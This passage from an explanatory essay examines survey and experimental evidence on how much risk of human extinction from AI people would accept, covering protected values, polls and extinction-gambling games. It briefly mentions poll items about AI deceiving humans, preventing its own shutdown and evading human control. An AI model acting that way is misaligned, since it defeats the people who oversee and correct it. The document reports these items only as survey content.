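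Iliev and colleagues describe one of Tetlock's experiments, on a market in body organs. According to Econlib, an economics website, 90% of participants in this research were opposed at first. Tetlock told the objectors that the market would operate only where it saved lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help paying for transplants, and that the rules would stop them from selling their organs out of financial need. Of those who had treated organs as sacred, 40% changed their minds.

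However, these additions changed who could sell organs and who could afford them, not just how the market was described. Someone who had objected because the rich would exploit the poor now had a good reason to stop objecting, so the 40% may include people whose objection had always been about fairness rather than taboo. The other 60% still objected even though the market would save lives and protect the poor.

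In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) ran a cleaner test by keeping the decisions the same and changing only whether people saw them separately or together. In one scenario, an epidemic will kill 600 children unless officials vaccinate them, but the vaccine will kill 480. One character, Julie, withholds the vaccine because she does not want to kill any children. Another, Rich, calculates the number of deaths and vaccinates.

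Forty-eight students rated decisions like these one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 8. Decisions to act, like Rich's, averaged 5.39 when the student had no protected value at stake and 4.30 when there was one. About two months later, 32 of the students rated both decisions side by side and clearly preferred the decision to act, whether or not they had a protected value.

Even in the separate ratings, students with a protected value at stake didn't rate Rich's kind of decision lower than Julie's, which averaged 4.07. And in every scenario the harm prevented a greater harm of the same kind. The experiment therefore suggests that a direct comparison helps people accept a tragic trade-off, but it doesn't show whether a comparison would make them more willing to take money for a life.

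Whether people give way also depends on the size of the benefit and how the harm is described. In another experiment, Bartels gave 71 students dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Of these students, 48 became more willing to cause the harm when the number of people in danger rose from six to 20, and 46 became less willing when the text described the harmful act in upsetting detail.

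### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

Psychologists have also argued about whether people mean "never" in a real public controversy. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans and found that 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of everyone surveyed) agreed that the government should prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, in general and by the thought of eating such food. Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, later found even higher rates of absolute opposition among opponents in France (93.1%) and Germany (87.4%).

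Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, replied that the American data contained no evidence of absolutism. They found that even among the supposed absolutists, beliefs about the food's harmfulness explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. They call this "empty absolutism", because people who truly didn't care about harm would not judge the food more harshly when they believed it was more harmful. The original authors rejected this criticism.

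The reply has a weakness, because beliefs about harm can result from a moral judgement as well as cause it. Someone who detests genetically modified food may come to think it dangerous for that reason, just as people with protected values tend to deny that any trade is necessary. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change people's beliefs about harm and see whether their opposition changed too.

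Critics have also disputed the role of disgust. They argue that the original survey did not measure disgust properly, and that a better measure, based on people's reluctance to put offensive things in their mouths, does not predict opposition to the food. They think opponents are mainly worried and suspicious. If so, the opposition may be less firm, because good evidence that the food is safe should reassure a worried person more than a disgusted one.

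Some people who tell a survey that the government should ban genetically engineered food whatever the benefits might still accept it if the odds of harm were very low, as some did with the engineered wheat in Baron and Leshner's study. But a worried consumer, like Ben in the Australian example, might not believe that the odds were that low.

### Extinction risk for growth or for a cure

A survey could offer different benefits in return for the same risk of extinction from AI. If the benefit is economic growth, the question poses a taboo trade-off, which in Fiske and Tetlock's terms applies market pricing to something people may think everyone shares. If the benefit is a cure for fatal diseases, the question comes closer to a tragic trade-off. We therefore expect more people to accept the risk for the cure, and fewer to be angry at the question. This is only a prediction, because the experiments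 described here were about things like organs, land, wheat and fish, not human extinction.

The peace deals give some reason to doubt it. Ginges and colleagues offered some of the settlers and refugees a life of peace and prosperity instead of money. Peace saves lives, yet absolutists reacted to this offer much as they did to money. Perhaps the mention of prosperity made it sound like a bribe, or perhaps a benefit must itself be sacred to soften a refusal. A cure and extinction are also less evenly matched than the lives of two boys, since a cure would save some people while extinction would kill everyone.

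Earlier questions in the questionnaire could also change the answers. Iliev and colleagues found that people were less willing to cause harm in an ordinary dilemma if they had just read dilemmas with much larger benefits. A question about growth might therefore get more refusals if it came straight after a question about curing every fatal disease.

More people might accept the risk for a cure than for growth only because they value a cure more. Anna, who weighs the benefits against the risk, would then change her answer without feeling that either trade was taboo. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adapting the story of the hospital director. They could describe an official who has to decide whether to accept the risk, and vary how long she thinks about it. If trading survival for growth is taboo, people should think worse of her for taking a long time, even if she finally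 refuses. They should think better of her for it if the choice between survival and a cure is tragic, whatever she decides. A difference in the size of the benefits alone would not produce that reversal.

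## How much AI risk do people say they would accept?

No survey seems to have asked the public for the highest chance of human extinction from AI that they would accept. Pollsters usually ask what people believe about the risk, or what they want governments and companies to do about it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had people use sliders to rate how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and how much impact extinction would have on society, from negligible to catastrophic. It also asked them whether to accelerate AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could set the sliders identically even if one thought a cure for most diseases would be worth that risk and the other thought nothing would be.

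The Australian survey of 2025 comes closer, because the researchers named a risk and offered something in return for it.

### A 1% risk and a ten-year wait

Researchers at the University of Queensland presented their bargain to 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Half refused it, and the rest either accepted or were unsure. Noetel does not report how many gave each of those two answers, or how many deaths the researchers counted as a catastrophe.

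Some of the people who took the bargain may have done so to protect humanity. In the 2024 round of the survey, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, people judged AI to be the third most likely cause of human extinction, after nuclear war and climate change. Since the bargain would solve climate change, anyone who still ranked the risks that way in 2025 could see it as removing a larger threat by accepting a smaller one. They could take it even if human survival was a protected value for them, much as Baron and Leshner's students were most willing to make exceptions that saved more of what they were protecting. The share of Australians with a protected value for survival could therefore be higher than half as well as lower.

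The researchers also found that 80% of Australians would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

More people backed the 10-year delay than refused the bargain, which makes sense if they were weighing costs against risks. Let D stand for how bad the wait would be in someone's eyes, and C for how bad the catastrophe would be. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, so she supports it when

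D < 0.045 × C,

or in other words when the catastrophe is more than about 22 times as bad as the wait. To refuse the bargain, she would have to think the catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Someone who puts both multiples at 50 would back the delay and still take the bargain.

People can back the delay without finding the remaining 0.5% risk acceptable. Someone who would never gamble with human survival would still prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% one. So the 80% who backed the delay probably include both people who would accept a small risk of catastrophe and people who would accept none.

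Waiting 10 or even 50 years may not be much of a sacrifice for Australians who think AI does more harm than good. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) put that majority at 65%. A 50-year delay would be a much greater sacrifice for people who are eager for what AI might bring, since most of those who are now middle-aged would not live to see it end. Their support for such a delay would be strong evidence of caution, but Noetel does not say how much of the support came from them.

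### As safe as flying

Noetel also reports that 94% of Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, whereas expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. This ratio appears to compare deaths per year, so it shouldn't be applied to the 1-in-30-million chance of dying on a flight, which he also mentions. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. Noetel asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners, each carrying 330 people, crashing every day, which would kill about that many people in a year.

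The figure of 600,000 deaths a year is a probability-weighted average, not a forecast of what will happen each year. Over 75 years, it adds up to 45 million deaths. Noetel's lowest estimate is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the calculation used that estimate, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average to produce 45 million expected deaths. Survey respondents may have imagined a much smaller catastrophe, or a larger one.

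The 2% risk is spread over the rest of the century, while the 1 in 30 million risk lasts a few hours. Comparing the odds directly would ignore that difference and produce an even more alarming ratio of 600,000 to 1.

Average deaths per year leave out much of what people care about. Passengers choose to fly, and even the worst crash leaves nearly everyone else in the world alive. Someone with a protected value for human survival might accept 150 deaths a year from faulty AI systems, as she accepts deaths from plane crashes, and still reject any chance of extinction.

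If we apply the aviation standard to extinction anyway, it allows an annual chance of about 1 in 53 million, which corresponds to 150 expected deaths a year with eight billion people alive. It is hard to believe that 94% of Australians meant this. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as aviation and yet did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. They may have been thinking of inspections, licences and accident investigations, and wanted the same for everyday AI products. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want strict rules for AI companies, but weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk they would accept.

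### Objections to AI itself

Some people might refuse the Australian bargain because they object to AI itself, whatever the odds of catastrophe. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. One statement they asked people to rate, that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, is close to Baron's test for a protected value. People answered on a seven-point scale, and the table combines the three levels of agreement into one category and the three levels of disagreement into another.

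| Statement | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 49.5% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 46.2% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 43.8% | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 33.8% | 30.6% | 35.6% |

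About a quarter of Americans (26.5%) agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Half of them agreed only "somewhat", which is odd because the statement is absolute, and only 7.1% of the sample strongly agreed. The total is well below the 45% of Americans who told Scott, Inbar and Rozin that the government should ban genetically modified food whatever its risks and benefits.

Some people may have answered without much thought. More of them said that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits than said that it is a matter of right and wrong, so at least a few must have called it wrong without agreeing that it was a moral question. More than a third thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Tanner and Medin found that some people feel a duty to act where others see a prohibition, and people may be split over AI in a similar way.

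In Eom and colleagues' survey, 59.4% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, more than twice the share who thought it wrong to create AI. Presumably many people believe that some uses of AI are off limits but don't want to do without the technology.

None of these statements mentioned extinction. The researchers described AI to participants with examples such as self-driving cars, apps that recognise faces in photos and apps that recommend films and music. A person could think all of these are fine and still refuse to risk human survival for a far more powerful system.

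The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults about more powerful systems between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) distinguishes expert-level AI, which would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, from superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute presented the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute calls for strong oversight of AI, so it had a stake in the answers.

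Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% said "never" and 40% wanted developers to wait. Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible.

Fewer people ruled out expert-level AI in the Bryson Gillette poll than called it wrong to create any AI at all in the Wisconsin survey, even though expert-level AI is much more powerful than an app that recommends films. The answer options are a more likely explanation than a change in opinion, which can hardly have shifted in the few days between the two polls. Bryson Gillette let people who were uneasy about AI say that it should wait until it is safe, whereas the Wisconsin survey only let them agree, disagree or give a neutral answer.

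The 34% who wanted superhuman AI to wait "until it is proven safe" may have meant different things by "safe". Some might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, while others might demand proof that there is no risk, which nobody could provide, so in practice they would never accept superhuman AI.

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate possible reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it. The same share said so about AI becoming impossible to control, 65% about the concentration of power, and 61% about the transformation of human society and values. Extinction did not stand out from the other risks, although we might expect it to if people treated survival as a protected value. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman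 AI.

However, people rated each reason separately, so they could call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI and scientific progress a good reason to build it, without deciding which mattered more. The 23% who called extinction a bad reason presumably don't want it to happen. Some may have thought it far-fetched, and others may have been confused by the wording.

People who scored higher on a test of what AI can already do were more worried about extinction. Of the highest scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The test covered whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scorers may be people who have read warnings about AI rather than those who understand the technology best.

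### Fear of extinction

Pollsters have much more data on how many people fear extinction than on how many would refuse to risk it. Roy Morgan asked Australians about extinction in October 2025. In the United States, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) also reports poll results.

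| Poll | Belief or worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years | 25% |
| The Argument (in Jain), US, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico (in The Express Tribune), US, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

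These figures range from a quarter to nearly three-quarters, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would not call it likely, but might call the risk moderate and say it concerns them. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "extinction". Some people may have pictured a collapse of civilisation with survivors, so the Politico result is not strictly about extinction.

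The Roy Morgan figure is harder to explain, because slightly fewer Australians agreed that there is "a risk" of extinction than Americans agreed that extinction is likely. Anything likely is also a risk, so more people should agree with the weaker statement. The Australian poll set a limit of 20 years and took place eight months earlier, and people may have taken "a risk" to mean a serious one.

Asking people how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival may suggest to them that it could. YouGov changed its questions in 2023 to avoid this. It first asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end the human race, then skipped the question about concern for people who said AI was incapable of doing so.

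People who fear what AI might do to humanity aren't necessarily thinking of runaway AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. These threats need different remedies, because safety research that keeps an AI under its owner's control does little to protect against an owner who wants to use it for harm.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

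*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans hold that view, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Other pollsters have found more support for a halt, depending on which other options they offered. The table includes results from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

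| Poll | Halt | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30% | Slow down: 47% |
| Politico (in The Express Tribune) | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks: 48% | Continue, because of the benefits: 31% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe: 63% | No regulation: 17% |
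| AI Policy Institute | The same ban: 21% | Mandatory safety standards: 66% |

The last two rows come from the same survey. Support for the ban was three times as high when the only alternative was no regulation as when people could choose safety standards. Voters who thought nobody should be allowed to build more powerful AI until research proves it safe, whatever the rules, would have picked the ban both times, so at most about a fifth of voters seem to hold that view.

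This doesn't show how many of these voters have a protected value for human survival, because none of the options involved accepting a known chance of disaster. The standards in the survey would require companies to stop AI from helping anyone make biological weapons and from evading human control. A voter who would never gamble with human survival could choose those standards because she believed they would work.

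The Politico question is more like a real trade-off, because people had to weigh a reduction in risk against the benefits of more advanced AI. Since 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose the pause. Some of them were presumably willing to run the risk for the benefits, while others may have been undecided or doubted that a pause would help. The pollsters gave no odds, so we can't tell how large a risk any of them would have accepted.

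Surveys that ask whether people agree with a single proposal find larger majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Bryson Gillette found that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both. These views are compatible, since development could pause now and resume slowly later, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which policy people preferred.

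A few questions mentioned a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This shows that most people would accept some delay for safety, although those who think AI is already moving too fast might see the slower pace as another benefit, just as Australians who see AI as mostly trouble might welcome a delay.

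People also want AI to slow down for many reasons unrelated to extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose greatest worry is that AI will take people's jobs, including his own. Their poll found that about 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. In Australia, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists people's top concerns as jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, and reports that almost two-thirds think AI is moving too fast.

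Some people might also want a halt because they distrust AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Like Ben, who doubted the odds in the Australian bargain, they may not believe what the companies tell them about safety. Distrust can also make people less cautious, because they have less reason to want a pause if they don't believe the warnings. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings about the end of humanity were marketing, meant to make their products seem more powerful or important.

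### A threat that few voters put first

Voters don't seem to treat AI as an urgent issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. We would expect more urgency if human survival were a protected value for the people who think extinction is likely. Lim and Baron found that people with protected values tend to get angry about violations and to think that everyone must try to stop them.

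A quarter of voters thought AI would probably end the human race but did not rank it among their top two issues, and only about 2% thought so and ranked it that high. People who thought extinction probable were hardly more likely than others to make AI a top issue (about 7% compared with about 5%). These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages and small groups of voters.

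Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. If so, some of the people who told the pollster that extinction was likely may have believed it less firmly than they believe that rents are rising. Such loosely held opinions are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real choice.

There are more charitable explanations for voters' choices. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone struggling to pay her bills may put those first without thinking they matter more than human survival. Voters may also name issues on which their vote could make a difference. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, so a voter who fears AI may not know whom to support. More voters may also have put AI near the top of their lists since The Argument's poll, which took place more than three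 months before September 2026. That month, according to The Express Tribune, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among those calling for slower development.

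## How do people judge and choose when extinction is a possible outcome?

Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, even among those who think it will probably end the human race. One possible reason is that they don't see extinction as very different from other enormous disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit expected most people to see it this way when he compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

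Parfit compared peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. Peace is the best of these outcomes and the death of everyone the worst, but he was interested in the size of the differences between them. According to *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019), he thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

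The answer depends on whether a person counts future lives. With eight billion people alive, the first step would kill 7.92 billion and the second only another 80 million. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and they might have descendants for a very long time. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in a paper also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10 quadrillion future lives, more than a million times the number alive today. Anyone who counts those lives will think that nearly all of the loss comes with the last 80 million deaths.

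### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,300 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford students. They changed the story so that an unspecified catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%, which made recovery more believable. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the death of 80% and the death of everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% dead to everyone dead. The researchers describe people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

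Each participant saw one of five versions. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad in each.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: the catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Default, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
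| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel so strongly for the victims that they focus on the immediate deaths, and the first difference involves far more of them. To weaken this sympathy, they also asked about zebras dying out and about people being sterilized instead of killed. In Britain, both versions roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Among Americans, the effect of the sterility version was small enough to be due to chance.

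These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. In the default version, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the students did so. Some may have misread the question, and others may have thought that surviving in a ruined world was worse than everyone dying.

In the reminder, the researchers told people that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after 80% of people died. Schubert thinks the reminder's large effect suggests that people's views about extinction are unstable, probably because they have seldom thought about it. But the reminder also gave them information. Someone who had assumed that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would soon die out had little reason to think the second step mattered much until she learned that humanity could recover.

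The utopian version went further and promised a future with no war, crime or depression. The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research, asked whether this description steered people's responses, and whether quick answers from an online sample are very informative. The utopian version does show that most people think extinction is worse when there is more to lose, but it is a poor guide to what people think about extinction in the real world. In a separate American sample of 183 people, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51), but on average people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

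Most people in the other samples did not think that extinction was uniquely bad, which seems puzzling given the answers from that separate sample. Its members felt strongly that humanity must prevent extinction (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.7). They even leaned towards the view that reducing the risk deserves funding more than areas such as education and health care do (5.4).

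The two findings are compatible if people want to prevent extinction mainly because it would kill everyone. They would then be protecting human lives, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people violates that value almost as badly as extinction does. Dev, who would never risk human survival for any benefit, might answer differently, since only the second step ends humanity. But he may also have a protected value for lives. In that case no benefit could justify either step, and he would have no obvious way to say which was worse.

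If most people are protecting lives, replacing "catastrophe" with "extinction" in a survey might change fewer answers than Parfit's argument suggests, at least when the catastrophe kills nearly everyone. The new wording would probably matter more if people had pictured a disaster that killed a few million.

Some people seem to care about the survival of humanity for its own sake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues suspected that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of its members. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, they report that people preferred a humanity with fewer people alive at a time that lasted longer, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner.

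People who work on the problem answer Parfit's question as he did. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who called reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) their most important cause. In the default version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this belief may have led them to the cause, but they may have learned it from others after joining. Members of the British and American public who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

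Arguments seem to have less effect on how highly people prioritise preventing human extinction. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Reasoned arguments did little to change how important participants thought prevention was compared with other issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's very highest priority.

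People can put something else first when the risk of extinction is 5% and still refuse to raise that risk by one percentage point for any benefit, so the 30% is not a level of risk they accept. However, if people gave survival infinite value and thought money could reduce the risk, we would expect them to make preventing extinction the top priority at 5% too.

### The Extinction Gambling Task

People risk nothing by giving opinions about imaginary catastrophes. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) therefore had people play a game for real money to see how they choose when a mistake is permanent and costly.

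In each of 100 rounds, a player chooses between two gambles. The safe one pays 1p half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky one has a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction". When extinction happens, a piggy bank on the screen turns into a mushroom cloud, and the player has to sit through the remaining rounds without earning anything. The risky gamble pays 4.75p on average and the safe one 0.5p.

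The game has two versions. In the Keep version, a player who goes extinct keeps what she has already earned. In the Lose version, she loses that too.

In the Keep version, extinction costs only the earnings still to come, so it makes sense to play safe first and gamble at the end, when there is little left to lose. Suppose a player is deciding whether to finish with k risky gambles or with k − 1. The extra gamble is worth 5p on average if she survives it and all the risky gambles before it, which has a probability of 0.95^k. It replaces a safe gamble worth 0.5p. She should therefore add it whenever

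0.95^k × 5p > 0.5p,

which is true for every k up to 44. The best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble for the last 44. This earns about £1.13 on average, compared with 50p for never gambling, even though it ends in extinction about nine times out of ten.

The Lose version calls for more caution. Let S be the total the player expects to take home from all the other rounds, counting past earnings and assuming that she plays safe from now on. If she takes the risky gamble, she has a 95% chance of keeping S and earns 4.75p on average. If she plays safe, she keeps S for certain and earns 0.5p. The risk is worth taking when

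0.95 × S + 4.75p > S + 0.5p,

or in other words when S is less than 85p. At the start S is about 50p, so she should gamble. Each win adds nearly 10p, and after about four wins she has too much to lose and should play safe for the rest of the game. This is only an approximation. Maier and colleagues found the exact solution by computer, working backwards from the last round, and were surprised that it begins with risks.

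The table compares the best strategies with what 157 players did, 90 of them in the Keep version and 67 in the Lose version.

| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Survive all 100 rounds with the best strategy | 10% | 67% |
| Players who survived | 23% | 57% |
| Players' estimated rate of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |

Players understood the difference between the versions, correctly taking more risks as the game went on in the Keep version and fewer in the Lose version. In the Keep version, the best strategy was to take no risks before round 56, but players took many. More of them still survived than would have under the best strategy, so they presumably took too few risks later. In the Lose version, the gap between 57% and 67% could be due to chance.

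In an earlier report on the game, *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, Maier, Kellen and colleagues (2023) were more critical, calling players far too willing to take risks in the early rounds. At the time, the researchers believed that the order of choices made no difference in the Lose version. In their later solution, they recommend starting with risks in that version, which may partly explain why their verdict changed.

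*Decision making under extinction risk* describes three further experiments with the game. Players again chose broadly sensible strategies, but they took risks to win back their losses, responded too little to the amount at stake, and neglected what they could have earned in later rounds. The last mistake resembles Schubert and colleagues' finding that people gave too little thought to the future that extinction would take away.

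### Losing a bonus and losing everyone

A typical player was risking a bonus of about a pound or less, and received $1.50 for taking part whatever happened. Few people would have a protected value for such a small sum, so the game is little evidence of whether people would refuse to gamble with human survival. It does test whether they can reason about a permanent loss that rules out all later gains, which would probably be no easier if humanity's future were at stake.

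The Lose version can't show whether a player is refusing the risky gamble on principle. A player who never takes it gives up less than 10p on average compared with the best strategy, so someone who refuses on principle would look much like someone who calculates how to earn the most.

Maier and colleagues also judge players by how much money they can expect to make. This is reasonable for a game about money, but people with protected values dispute that human survival should be treated the same way. If humanity were at stake, someone who followed the best strategy for the Keep version would accept a 90% chance of extinction because there is little future left to lose in the last rounds. Players know that there are 100 rounds, whereas nobody knows how long humanity could last.

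The game also doesn't raise the objections that Ben and Carla had to the Australian bargain. Ben would have no reason to doubt the odds, which the researchers state exactly, and Carla couldn't object about consent because each player risks only her own bonus. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a further experiment that would add some of what is missing by comparing the solo game with a group version in which people may leave others to pay for safety. The researchers intend to test whether teaching people the best strategy or letting the group vote helps more.

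### Taking the same risk again and again

Anyone who runs a small risk repeatedly has to survive it every time. If the risk is p each time and the outcomes are independent, the chance of surviving all n times is (1 − p)^n. The table gives some examples.

| Risk each time | Survive 10 times | Survive 50 times | Survive 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 8% |
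| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

A person who takes a 2.5% risk of death 100 times has about an 8% chance of surviving. To keep the total risk over 100 rounds below 1%, she would have to keep the risk in each round below about 1 in 10,000. Surveys like the Australian one offer a single gamble, so we can't assume that people who accept a 1% risk once would accept it every year.

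Risks compound in this way only if they are independent. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 5% risk of extinction every year. The risk in the first year is 2.5%, but the chance of surviving a century is about 50%, because if the technology is safe, it is safe every year. An independent 2.5% risk each year would leave only an 8% chance. Each year without a disaster also makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

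*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a follow-up to the gambling task, a game of 100 rounds in which the risk of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction wiped out all earnings, as in the Lose version, but each 2p a player spent halved the risk for that round.

The first 2p cuts a 10% risk by five percentage points but a 2.5% risk by only 1.25 points. For a player with £1 to lose, including what she expects to earn later, cutting the risk by five points is worth about 5p, and cutting it by another 2.5 points is worth about 2.5p. She should therefore spend 4p to bring a 10% risk down to 2.5%, but not another 2p, which would buy only 1.25p worth of safety. For the same reason, she should spend 2p on a 5% risk and nothing on a 2.5% risk.

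Players spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Overspending on small risks resembles zero-risk bias, the preference for eliminating a small risk over a larger reduction in total risk, although repeated halving never brings a risk to zero.

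### Several risks at once

Humanity faces more than one threat to its survival, and money spent on reducing one can't be spent on another. So even people who would never trade survival for anything else have to decide which risk to reduce first.

Suppose there are two independent risks of extinction, one of 50% and one of 10%. Humanity has to survive both, so its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. An organisation can cut one of them by ten percentage points. If it cuts the larger risk to 40%, the chance of survival rises to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If it removes the smaller risk, the chance rises only to 0.5 × 1, or 50%, because removing the smaller risk doesn't help in the cases where the larger one kills everyone anyway.

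*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes rather than a 3.2% chance.

In one study, 2,072 Americans imagined running an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. For each of six problems, participants divided $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would help. Their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the disasters would happen.

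The best way to divide the budget depends on a ratio that Elga and colleagues call complacency. A disaster's complacency is the current chance of surviving it divided by the number of percentage points that the whole budget would add. Money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. For example, if the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving disaster A from 20% to 60%, or disaster B from 60% to 90%, the ratios are 20/40 = 0.5 for A and 60/30 = 2 for B. Spending everything on A gives a 36% chance of surviving both, compared with 30% for dividing the money equally and 18% for spending it all on B.

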